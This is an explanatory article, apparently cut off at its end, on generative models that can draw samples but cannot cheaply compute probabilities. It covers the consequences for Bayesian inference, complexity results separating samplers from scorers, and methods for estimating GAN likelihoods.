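# Generative models that can sample but cannot score, and what this means for Bayesian inference

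## What a generative model can be asked to do

A generative model is a computer model of a probability distribution over complex objects, such as images, sentences, molecules or medical records. Engineers fit it to a large set of examples, and it produces new objects that resemble them. The best-known generative models are image generators and the large language models behind chatbots. Scientific simulators also count, because a program that uses random numbers to imitate an epidemic or a particle collision defines a distribution over outcomes, even if nobody can write down a formula for it.

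Bayesian inference revises beliefs in light of evidence, using the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. A generative model that has learned a distribution often can't supply these probabilities, or can do so only with an impractical amount of computation. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, treats generating samples and estimating probabilities as two distinct learning tasks, and warns that success at one does not imply success at the other. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, had already sorted generative models into those that return an estimate of the density, those that return only samples, and those that do both.

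### Four requests

Let x = (x₁, …, x_D) be an object with D parts, which might be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries in a patient's record. Its distribution is p(x).

To *sample* is to draw an outcome at random from the distribution, so that more probable outcomes come up more often. A die roll and a generated image are both samples.

To *score* an outcome x is to compute p(x), the probability that the model gives it. For continuous quantities, p(x) is a density, because any exact value has probability zero. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over it, so a narrow region can have a high density but little probability. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, gives the example of a distribution with 99.9% of its probability in a broad hump around −10 and 0.1% in a very narrow spike at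 9. The density is about 0.8 at the top of the spike but only about 0.2 at the top of the hump. When x is observed data, its score is the *likelihood* of the data under the model.

Whether a model can easily score an outcome can depend on whether the model generated it. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) list scoring a model's own samples and scoring arbitrary data as separate abilities. One design they describe, the inverse autoregressive flow, samples quickly but is slow to evaluate a likelihood. This is a drawback for Bayesian inference because the evidence always comes from outside the model.

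A *marginal* is the probability of part of an outcome, or of an event, with everything else left open. Split x into a part y of interest and a remainder z. The marginal of y adds up the joint probability over every value z could take:

p(y) = ∫ p(y, z) dz,

with a sum in place of the integral when z is discrete. Being able to score whole outcomes does not make this easy. If z consists of 100 yes/no entries, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, and done naively each one is a separate call to the scorer.

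A *conditional* is the distribution of one part once another part is fixed:

p(y | z) = p(y, z) / p(z).

Computing a conditional requires the same sum, because its denominator is a marginal. A user can also ask only for samples from the conditional, for example by typing the first half of a sentence for a language model to complete. Real questions combine conditioning and marginalisation. Peharz describes a doctor who wants to infer a patient's cerebral blood flow from twenty EEG measurements, two of which are missing because the sensors dropped out. The right answer conditions on the eighteen readings and marginalises over the two missing ones.

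A model may handle one of these requests well and another poorly. *Towards Representation Learning with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2016) points out that a model's tractability, meaning its ability to give an exact answer in a reasonable amount of computing time, depends on the class of query.

### Bayes' rule, with numbers

The joint probability of a hypothesis h and evidence e factors in two ways, as p(e | h) p(h) and as p(h | e) p(e). Setting the two equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule:

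p(h | e) = p(e | h) p(h) / p(e).

The left-hand side of Bayes' rule is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. On the right, p(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and computing it requires scoring h. Computing the likelihood, p(e | h), requires scoring the evidence conditional on h. The marginal p(e) is the sum of p(e | h′) p(h′) over every hypothesis h′ under consideration. A model that can only sample does not return any of these three probabilities directly.

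Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A symptom appears in 90% of those who have the disease and in 5% of those who don't. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The marginal also includes people who have the symptom but not the disease, so it is 0.009 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. The posterior is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%.

The marginal cancels when we only compare two hypotheses. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%, as before. This avoids the sum over hypotheses but still requires both likelihoods, which a model that can only sample does not provide.

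If we have only a program that simulates people, and not the three percentages, we can still estimate how likely someone with the symptom is to have the disease. Each run returns whether one simulated person has the disease and whether they have the symptom. In 10,000 runs, roughly 100 people have the disease, and about 90 of those have the symptom. Of the other 9,900, about 495 have the symptom. We then discard everyone without the symptom. Of the 585 or so people who remain, 90 have the disease, which is 15%. This procedure, called *rejection sampling*, produces samples from the conditional distribution without the program ever computing a probability. With 585 samples, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which more runs would reduce.

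The method works very well for evidence this common, but a doctor with a full record wants to use more than one symptom. Suppose the record contains thirty independent yes/no findings, and a simulated patient matches each one half the time. The probability of matching all thirty is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2019), in its analysis of such loops, states the lemma that an event of probability p takes 1/p trials on average to occur for the first time. A single match therefore takes about a billion runs on average, and 585 matches take about 600 billion. Each further finding of the same kind doubles the number of runs. If the record includes a measurement on a continuous scale, an exact match has probability zero. A model that could score the record would need only two evaluations, one under each hypothesis.

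Figures more extreme than one in a billion also occur. *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (2018) analysed rejection sampling in Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from one conditional distribution per variable. For some real-world networks, the expected sampling time exceeded 10¹⁸.

### The price of counting

The same arithmetic governs any attempt to read probabilities off samples. The obvious estimate of an event's probability p is the fraction of n samples in which it occurs, known as the *Monte Carlo* estimate. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is

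√((1 − p) / (np)),

which for small p is close to 1/√(np), as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) shows. The product np is just the expected number of hits. For a rare event, then, 10% error takes about 100 hits, and all that varies is how long one waits for them. An event of probability one half needs 100 samples for 10% error. An event with p = 10⁻⁶ needs about 10⁸. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) works the one-in-a-million case for 1% error and arrives at 10¹⁰.

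With too few samples, the estimated probability of a rare event is often exactly zero. A batch of 100,000, for example, contains no instance of a one-in-a-million event about nine times in ten. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts this as a substantial error, because it measures error relative to the true probability. An estimate of zero is still within a millionth of the truth, which is close enough for many purposes but not for Bayes' rule, which depends on the ratio of likelihoods. If the evidence turns up under neither hypothesis, the estimated ratio is 0/0.

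Sampling has one great strength: the formula does not contain the dimension D. Whether an image has ten pixels or ten million, only the event's probability p matters, so samples answer questions about common events well even for enormous objects. *Einsum Networks* (2020) calls the Monte Carlo strategy unreliable and computationally demanding "for all but the simplest inference queries". That seems right for queries that condition on detailed evidence, but it is too pessimistic for broad unconditional ones.

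### The main families of model

Five families account for most deep generative modelling. In *Marginal Flow*, Negri, Jahn and colleagues (2025) name sampling and density evaluation as the two fundamental operations, and observe that most models gain efficiency at one by losing it at the other. Each family's balance between the two depends on how it builds its distribution.

*Autoregressive models*, which include virtually all large language models, build an object one element at a time. A neural network computes the probability of each element given the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities, p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), is an exact score. The elements must be sampled in order, which can be slow. Goodfellow reported in 2016 that WaveNet, a speech model, took two minutes of computation to generate one second of audio.

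*Normalizing flows* pass simple random noise, usually Gaussian, through a chain of invertible transformations. Running the chain backwards from x recovers the noise that produced it. The density of x is then the density of that noise, corrected for how much the chain stretches or squeezes space. This density is exact, but computing it this way requires every step to be invertible, and in the standard design the noise must have as many dimensions as the data.

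*Variational autoencoders* (VAEs) draw a random code z, usually much smaller than the data, feed it to a network that returns a distribution over x, and draw the output from that distribution. Many codes could have led to the same x, so its score is an integral over all of them, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, which is intractable. A VAE instead provides the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable number that never exceeds the true log-likelihood.

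*Generative adversarial networks* (GANs) also turn random noise into an object in a single pass. The generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated objects from real ones. The noise typically has fewer dimensions than the data, so the outputs lie on a thin surface within the space of possible objects. Duarte and colleagues note that almost all real data then has likelihood zero.

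A GAN is the standard example of an *implicit model*, one defined only by a procedure that produces samples. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) puts the simulators used in climate science, population genetics and ecology in the same class. Duarte and colleagues also apply the term to VAEs. This is defensible but blurs a useful distinction, because a VAE has an explicit formula for its density, though the formula contains an intractable integral.

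*Diffusion models* learn to remove Gaussian noise, which is added to real examples in growing amounts during training. To generate an example, they start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. Sources disagree on whether these models can score an outcome. Tewari says recovering the density is typically intractable, while Duarte and colleagues say the models provide exact log-likelihoods. The disagreement is mostly about how much computation scoring takes. An equation called the probability-flow ODE yields a likelihood, but it requires running a numerical solver for each outcome, and Negri and colleagues say such solvers take a lot of computation in the closely related flow-matching models.

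The word "score" has two meanings here. To score a point is to compute its probability density, but the *score function* that a diffusion model learns is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data. It gives the direction in which a small change to x would raise the density fastest. Multiplying a function by ten everywhere leaves the gradient of its logarithm unchanged, so the score function at a point does not show how probable that point is. A "score-based model" therefore cannot score a point without heavy computation.

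None of the five gives arbitrary marginals and conditionals with little computation. Autoregressive models come closest, since conditioning on the beginning of an object takes no extra computation, but the order of the elements determines which questions are easy to answer. *Deep Multivariate Models with Parametric Conditionals* (2026) gives the small example of a model built as p(x) p(y | x) p(z | x, y), which can predict y from x, but not y from x and z. Similarly, a language model can readily continue a given opening but has no comparable way to sample openings that lead to a given ending.

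Probabilistic circuits, the subject of Peharz's thesis, are a sixth family and handle all four requests exactly. They are networks of weighted sums and products over simple distributions, with rules about which variables each node may combine. Leland and Choi (2025) report in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that computing a marginal takes time linear in the size of a suitable circuit, although the task is #P-hard in general (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula). However, some distributions that other models represent compactly need an exponentially large circuit.

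The table lists what each family can do besides counting and rejection, which work with any sampler and take the usual 1/p draws per match. "Exact" means faithful to the model's own distribution, which may still represent the world poorly.

| Family | Draw a sample | Score an outcome | Compute a marginal | Sample from a conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | Exact, one element at a time | Exact | Exact for an opening segment; otherwise high cost | Exact given an opening segment; otherwise high cost |
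| Normalizing flows | Exact | Exact | High cost | High cost |
| VAEs | Exact, one pass | Lower bound; closer estimates at high cost | High cost | High cost |
| GANs | Exact, one pass | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Diffusion models | Approximate, many steps | Lower bound; the likelihood itself at high cost | High cost | Approximate, at high cost |
| Probabilistic circuits | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |

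## Why a cheap sampler may have no cheap scorer

The code of a sampler already determines every probability. Suppose a program g turns r random bits into an outcome. All 2ʳ settings of those bits (the seeds) are equally likely, so the probability of x is the share of seeds that produce it:

p(x) = (number of seeds b with g(b) = x) / 2ʳ.

Tewari uses this formula to show that a sampler and a scorer are interchangeable when computation is unlimited. You can turn a scorer into a sampler by listing every outcome, laying the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, picking a uniformly random point and returning the outcome it falls on. Both conversions work by enumeration. Turning a sampler into a scorer takes 1,024 runs of the program with ten random bits and about 10⁹⁰ with 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So when a sampler can't score,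 the obstacle is computing time rather than missing information, and practical scoring depends on whether some cleverer method can count the seeds without listing them.

### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) makes the distinction precise for outcomes that are strings of n bits. It treats programs as circuits of logic gates and measures computation by circuit size. It calls a sampler for a distribution D a *generator*, meaning a circuit that takes uniformly random bits and outputs a string with exactly the distribution D. It calls a scorer for D an *evaluator*, meaning a circuit that takes a string y and outputs D[y], the probability of y, in binary. Either one counts as efficient if its size is polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and an evaluator that lists all the seeds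 does not meet this standard.

A distribution with an efficient generator may have no efficient evaluator, or it may have one that nobody can find from samples. Kearns and colleagues give an example of each.

### Counting with OR gates

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuits here have a single layer of OR gates, each reading at most k random bits. Several gates may read the same bit, which correlates their outputs. Sampling only requires drawing the random bits and computing each gate once. But for any k of 3 or more, Kearns and colleagues prove that there is a fixed sequence of such circuits, one for each size, for which computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard.

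The proof hides a counting problem inside an output. The problem concerns formulas like

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃),

in which every clause asks for at least one of two variables to be true and nothing is negated. Finding one satisfying assignment is trivial, since making every variable true always works. Counting them all exactly is #P-complete, as hard as any problem in the class #P.

For formulas on m variables, the circuit has a random bit xᵢ for each variable and a random bit zᵢⱼ for each pair of variables, that is, for each clause that could appear. Each pair also has two outputs:

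wᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ

yᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ or xᵢ or xⱼ.

The output that encodes a formula has wᵢⱼ equal to 0 for every clause in the formula, wᵢⱼ equal to 1 for every other pair, and every yᵢⱼ equal to 1. A seed that produces this output must have zᵢⱼ equal to 1 wherever wᵢⱼ is 1, which makes yᵢⱼ equal to 1 whatever the values of xᵢ and xⱼ. Where wᵢⱼ is 0, the seed must have zᵢⱼ equal to 0, and then yᵢⱼ is 1 exactly when xᵢ or xⱼ is 1, which is the condition the clause imposes.

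The formula above has three variables, so the circuit has three pairs and six random bits. The chosen output has w₁₂ = w₂₃ = 0, w₁₃ = 1 and all three y's equal to 1. The control bits w fix z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃, which take the required values with probability 1/8. The x's must then satisfy the formula. If x₂ is 1, both clauses hold whatever the other two variables are, which gives four assignments. If x₂ is 0, both x₁ and x₃ must be 1, which gives one more. So 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, and the output has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone with an evaluator could multiply 5/64 by 64 to learn that the formula has five solutions.

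With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs. Sampling takes 5,050 coin flips and 9,900 gates, which a laptop can handle easily. Scoring the chosen output means counting solutions among 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Waiting for the output to appear in samples is also hopeless, because its probability is at most 2⁻⁴⁹⁵⁰.

Because the circuits are fixed and only the output varies, even an engineer with unlimited time to design a scorer for one particular circuit could not make it small. More precisely, these distributions have no polynomial-size evaluators unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in #P, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

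The theorem is about exact scores, and approximate counting is sometimes easy even when exact counting is hard. Rubinfeld and Dour (2026), in *Lecture 11*, give the example of formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are true when every condition in at least one of several lists holds. Counting their solutions exactly is #P-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen relative error.

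For other programs, even a rough score is hard to compute. Suppose a program draws a random assignment for a formula with negations and longer clauses, and prints 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The probability of printing 1 is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. An estimate within any fixed factor of this probability must be zero when there are no solutions and positive otherwise, so computing it would decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Running the program a few thousand times doesn't solve this problem, because it can't distinguish a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero.

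### Learning to sample without learning to score

The difficulty remains even when the circuit is completely known, as it is in the 100-variable example above. Kearns and colleagues also show that, for small k, a learner can reconstruct the circuit exactly from samples alone.

The algorithm uses how often gates output 0. A gate that reads three random bits outputs 0 only if all three are 0, which happens in 1/8 of samples, so the algorithm can infer from this frequency how many bits the gate reads. Two gates are both 0 with probability 1/2ᵘ, where u is the number of distinct bits they read between them. If two three-input gates are both 0 in 1/32 of samples, they read five distinct bits and must share one. The algorithm uses such frequencies for small groups of gates to work out the overlaps and rebuild the circuit one gate at a time, up to the names of the hidden bits. For a fixed k, its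 running time is polynomial in n. The rebuilt circuit has exactly the right distribution but is still intractable to score, and more training data would not change that.

Scoring can be easy even when output bits share random bits. Replacing the OR gates with parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, makes it easy because each output bit is then either a parity of earlier output bits or a fresh coin flip independent of them. Suppose three parity gates take the pairs (r₁, r₂), (r₂, r₃) and (r₁, r₃) as inputs. The third output always equals the parity of the first two, so the string 110 has probability 1/4 and the string 111 has probability zero. In general, a string that satisfies all the dependencies has score 1/2ᶠ, where f is the number of fresh flips, and any other string has score zero.

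The second kind of example, where an evaluator exists but a learner can't find it, uses a "hidden coin". Someone multiplies two large primes to get N. Each sample is N and a number y, which is a square modulo N with probability r and a non-square otherwise. Anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares, and so can score y. No efficient method is known for doing this without the primes, and cryptographers commonly assume that none exists.

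A learner without the primes can still sample. It stores the numbers it has seen, picks one at random and multiplies it by a fresh random square modulo N. The result is a new number that is a square exactly when the stored one was. The new numbers therefore contain squares in the same proportion as the stored ones, which is close to r if the learner has stored enough. But the learner cannot tell whether any given number is a square, and it has no way of finding out what r is.

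### Easy to score, hard to sample

Sampling can also be harder than scoring. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor constructed a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently obtain an evaluator but can't feasibly obtain even an approximate generator. As Tewari describes the construction, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but producing new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is believed to be intractable without a secret key.

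Digital signatures can be used to build a distribution that is easy to score but hard to sample without the private key. Suppose each message has exactly one valid signature, and the distribution picks one of 2ᵐ messages uniformly and attaches its signature. Anyone with the public key can score a pair by checking the signature, since the probability is 2⁻ᵐ if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Sampling a new pair requires signing a message, which is forgery without the private key.

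A small generator does exist in this example, since the owner of the key has one. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) makes the same distinction in the related case of uniform distributions over all inputs that a given circuit accepts, pointing out that every such distribution might have a small generator even if generators are hard to construct.

### Sampling one bit at a time

Scoring is possible with a stronger kind of sampler, one that can draw each bit with the earlier bits held at given values. By the chain rule, which autoregressive models use to score, the probability of any string is the product of each bit's conditional probability given the earlier bits. Even if the sampler can't compute these conditional probabilities, we can estimate each one by drawing the bit repeatedly and counting how often it matches the string, then multiply the estimates.

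Conditional sampling needs far fewer draws. Take a 100-bit string in which every factor is 1/2, so that its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Estimating this probability to within 10% from ordinary samples takes about 10³² draws, because the string must appear around 100 times. With conditional samples, 10,000 draws per factor give each factor a relative error of 1%. These 100 independent errors combine to about 10%, so a million draws are enough.

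The OR-gate example shows that the ordinary sampler lacks a fast way to draw conditional samples. The three control bits have probability 1/8. Given those, y₁₂ is 1 with probability 3/4 and y₁₃ is certain to be 1. Of the six assignments that satisfy the first clause, five also satisfy the second, so the last factor is 5/6. The product 1/8 × 3/4 × 5/6 is again 5/64. No factor is small, even for larger formulas, because satisfying some clauses makes the variables more likely to be 1 and so never makes another clause less likely to hold. Fast conditional samples would therefore give a good approximate score. But the circuit flips all its hidden coins at once, so the only way to hold the earlier outputs fixed is to rerun it until they happen to match.

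The same product underlies a classical result about counting. If a problem has F solutions, a uniform sampler returns each with probability 1/F, so scoring any one solution gives F. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* that, for self-reducible problems, a polynomial-time algorithm for either approximate counting or almost uniform sampling gives one for the other. A problem is *self-reducible* if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same type. For example, setting x₁ to true in a formula leaves a formula in the remaining variables.

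To turn a sampler into a counter, Rubinfeld and Dour draw solutions and measure the share in which x₁ is true. They then fix x₁ at its more common value and repeat with x₂. After n steps a single solution remains, and the product of the shares of the chosen values estimates 1/F. To turn a counter into a sampler, we count the solutions with x₁ true and those with x₁ false, choose between the two values with probability proportional to the counts, and repeat with x₂. If the counts are exact, the ratios cancel and every solution has probability exactly 1/F. If they are approximate, the errors compound over the n steps, so each count has to be accurate to about 1/n of the final error allowed.

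Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, shows how to estimate the number of matchings in a network from random samples. A matching is a set of links of which no two share an endpoint. The method deletes the links one at a time and estimates the share of matchings that survives each deletion. At least half survive, because each matching that used the deleted link can be paired with a surviving one, the same matching without that link. This makes each share easy to estimate. For m links, a simple analysis requires a total number of samples that grows roughly as m³, and a more careful analysis reduces this to roughly m².

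The equivalence is consistent with the OR-gate theorem because it assumes a sampler for every smaller problem that arises along the way, which amounts to a conditional sampler, while the OR circuit samples only the unconstrained distribution. Scoring evidence can also be harder than counting. A counting algorithm can pick the more common value at every step because any solution will do, but scoring must use the values in the evidence. If one bit of the evidence has a conditional probability of one in a million, estimating that probability takes many millions of draws, even with a perfect conditional sampler.

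### Conditional-sampling oracles

*On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) examines how much conditional samples would help if they were available on demand. It studies an *oracle*, an idealised source of answers, that accepts any set S of outcomes and returns a sample from the distribution restricted to S.

When restricted to just two outcomes, a and b, the oracle returns a with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), so if a comes up three times as often as b, it is three times as probable. A few hundred draws can establish this ratio even if both outcomes are far too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

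With such an oracle, Chakraborty and colleagues can test whether a distribution over N outcomes is uniform or far from uniform using a number of samples that does not depend on N. Ordinary sampling needs about √N samples, or about a million for 40-bit strings. They also build an "explicit persistent sampler", which samples from a distribution close to the original and can compute the exact probability of each outcome under that distribution. It conditions only on intervals produced by repeatedly halving the list of outcomes. For bit strings in numerical order, each interval is the set of strings with a given beginning, so the construction needs the same conditionals as the chain rule.

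*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) addresses scoring more directly, with a procedure that estimates the probability of a given outcome to within a factor of 1 ± ε. However, the procedure may return "unknown" on a set of outcomes with total probability below ε. This matters little for describing the bulk of a distribution, but surprising evidence could easily fall in that set. The oracle has another limit, since Chakraborty and colleagues show that testing at least one property takes a number of conditional samples proportional to N. These results also count only queries to the oracle, and answering a query with a real model may itself be intractable.

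### What this implies for trained networks

Neural networks can imitate the OR circuits. For bits a, b and c, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals their OR, and a single standard network unit can compute it. Therefore, unless small circuits can solve #P, no efficient method can give exact scores for every output of every neural sampler. This rules out a universal converter that turns any trained generator into a scorer, but it does not show that any particular trained GAN is hard to score.

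Worst-case hardness may also be confined to unusual outputs. In a typical run of the 100-variable circuit, about 50 of the x's are 0. Whenever two of these belong to a pair whose z is also 0, the output y for that pair is 0, which shows that both x's are 0. Each zero x is paired with about 49 others, and each pair's z is 0 with probability 1/2, so almost certainly every zero x can be identified this way. Each x equal to 1 can then be identified from a pair with a known zero, where z is 0 but y is 1. A typical output thus identifies its seed uniquely, and its probability is exactly 2⁻⁵⁰⁵⁰. The hard outputs, in which every y is 1, practically never occur.

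That is only partly reassuring for Bayesian inference. If one of the hypotheses describes the world well, the evidence will probably look like a typical sample from the model under that hypothesis. But Bayes' rule also requires the likelihood of the same evidence under the wrong hypotheses, and the evidence may be very atypical of samples from the model under those.

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models avoid this problem by restricting how they sample. In a flow, each outcome comes from exactly one seed, so scoring it doesn't require counting the seeds that produce it. An autoregressive model computes its conditional probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

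A model with a built-in scorer can still give wrong scores, because training has to find the right distribution. Kearns and colleagues describe strings of random bits followed by a final bit, which is the parity of a secret subset of the earlier bits, flipped with some fixed probability. A small automaton can both sample and score these strings, but under a standard assumption about learning parities from noisy data, no efficient algorithm can learn an accurate scorer for such automata from samples. In *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022) obtain similar hardness from any weak pseudorandom function, whose values at random inputs look random to every efficient algorithm. They prove that it is hard to learn to score the resulting distributions, and list as open whether it is also hard to learn to sample from them.

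## Inference from simulators and other sample-only models

GAN generators and scientific simulators are both implicit models. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan treat training a GAN and fitting a simulator to data as the same statistical problem.

In a simulator, many hidden histories can lead to the same outcome. Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues (2018), in *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference*, point out that one run of a realistic simulator can involve many millions of hidden random variables, and the likelihood is an integral over all of them. Their toy example is a Galton board, in which balls bounce down through rows of nails into bins, and only the final bin is observed. If every nail sends the ball left with the same probability, the binomial formula gives each bin's probability. If the probability varies from nail to nail, a bin's probability is the sum of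 the probabilities of all the paths that end there, and a board with 20 rows has about a million paths. This sum can still be computed for large boards by working out the probability of each position row by row, although Brehmer and colleagues call it intractable. That method doesn't work for simulators with a richer hidden state.

### A density that is zero or infinite

GANs have the additional problem that their outputs lie on a thin surface. Suppose a generator draws one number z uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the point (z, z²). Every output lies on a curve in the plane. A strip around the curve contains all of the probability even as we shrink its area towards zero, so the density is infinite on the curve and zero everywhere else. The same happens when a GAN turns 50 random numbers into an image of 784 pixels. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu,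 Burda and colleagues, 2016) notes that the density at any particular point can be either infinite or exactly zero.

Real images usually fall where a GAN's density is zero. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, searched several GANs that produce excellent samples for the random input whose output came closest to a given image. For images the GAN had generated, the search found a near-perfect match. For training images, it typically found a realistic picture of something else, such as a different bird, with an error about ten times as large. If two hypotheses were each represented by a GAN, both would usually assign real evidence zero density, so the likelihood ratio would be 0/0.

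The usual repair is to add Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ to every output G(z). The density then becomes

p_σ(x) = ∫ N(x; G(z), σ²) p(z) dz,

where N is the Gaussian density of x around G(z). This is positive everywhere, but it belongs to the noisy model rather than to the original GAN. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* objects that Gaussian noise may be a poor assumption in high dimensions, as *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) puts it in discussing Wu and colleagues' method. Wu and colleagues tested the assumption and found that more flexible noise improved all their models, but not by enough to explain the differences between them.

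### Scoring a generator with added noise

The noisy density is still an integral over all codes. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw many codes, run the generator on each, and average the densities at x of Gaussians centered on the outputs. This is called a Parzen or kernel density estimate. In high dimensions almost no sample lands near x, so the estimate is far too low.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed that Parzen estimates of log-likelihood can't reliably rank models. The estimates are in nats, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in density. On handwritten digits, a GAN got 225 nats, and real training images, standing in for samples from a perfect model, got 243. A trivial model that picks one of 10,000 averaged digits got 313, even though its true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

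*Annealed importance sampling* does much better by approaching x gradually. Wu and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Draw a code z from the prior p(z) and give it a weight of 1.
2. Choose a sequence of exponents β that rises from 0 to 1. Each exponent defines an intermediate distribution over codes, proportional to p(z) p(x | z)^β. At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the posterior over codes that could have produced x.
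3. At each increase in β, multiply the weight by p(x | z) raised to the size of the increase. Then move z with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a procedure that makes random changes to z while leaving the current distribution intact.
4. Repeat with fresh codes and average the final weights. The average estimates p_σ(x).

Raising β from 0 to 1 in a single step gives the Parzen estimate. With thousands of small steps, the code can move gradually towards values that explain x, so the weights vary much less. The estimate of p_σ(x) is correct on average, but its logarithm tends to be too low, which makes it in effect a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

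Wu and colleagues used 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 independent chains for each image. They checked the accuracy on images that the models had generated. The true code for such an image is known, so they could also run the procedure backwards to get an upper bound in addition to the lower bound. The two bounds differed by about 1.5 nats or less for most of the six models and by about 10 nats for the worst. The same accuracy is not guaranteed on real images, for which no true code is available.

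The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats on real test digits. The number in each model's name is the dimension of its code.

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 351 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 409 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 300 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 260 |

The Parzen estimates took about as much computation, yet they put the two VAEs in the wrong order and shrank the 364-nat lead of VAE-50 over GAN-50 to 51 nats. Wu and colleagues also couldn't see a difference in quality between the two GANs by looking at samples. GAN-50 visibly got the digit frequencies wrong, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of images of that digit by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. The rest of the gap, hundreds of nats, must come from finer variation, and both GANs failed to reproduce some of the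 individual digits.

Newer GANs produce better samples but still have low likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Friedman and Weiss measured a log-likelihood of −7.27 bits per dimension for StyleGAN-XL, against −2.99 for a diffusion model. A model that gave all 256 possible values of every colour channel equal probability would get −8. Yet StyleGAN-XL did better than the diffusion model on a standard measure of sample quality. Part of the likelihood gap could come from the measurement, because Friedman and Weiss assumed Gaussian noise and used only 500 annealing steps and four chains.

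### A generator with an exact density

In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) removed both of those doubts by using a normalizing flow as the generator of a GAN, since a flow has an exact density without added noise. They trained the same design on CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood, by adversarial training, and by a mixture of the two.

| Training | Bits per dimension needed to encode test images (lower is better) | Inception rating of samples (higher is better) |
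|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

Adversarial training produced by far the best samples, but its likelihood was worse than the 8 bits a uniform distribution would give. The likelihood worsened during training even as the samples improved. The model was not memorising the training images, because their likelihood was about equally poor. A GAN's low likelihood can therefore be a real property of the distribution it has learned, and in that case a faster or more accurate way of computing the likelihood would not fix it.

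The training objective may explain this. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving almost no density to any real example. When Theis and colleagues used an objective related to GAN training to fit a single Gaussian to data with several clusters, it fitted one cluster well and missed the others. Such a model can produce convincing samples and still be nearly useless for Bayes' rule when the evidence comes from a cluster it missed.

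A model can also be useful for Bayesian inference when its samples are poor, so realistic samples are neither sufficient nor necessary. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a good image model and the other 99% from noise. Its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the good model, while differences between models on CIFAR-10 can run to thousands of nats. The mixture is also almost as useful as the good model for inferring missing pixels, because any real image is so improbable under the noise that the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the good component.

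### Comparing two samplers with a classifier

Comparing two hypotheses requires only the ratio of their likelihoods, and we can estimate this ratio from samples without scoring under either one. Draw equal numbers of samples from p and q, mix them, and train a classifier D(x) to give the probability that x came from p. Before seeing x, the odds are even. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier is therefore

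D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

and rearranging gives the density ratio

p(x) / q(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

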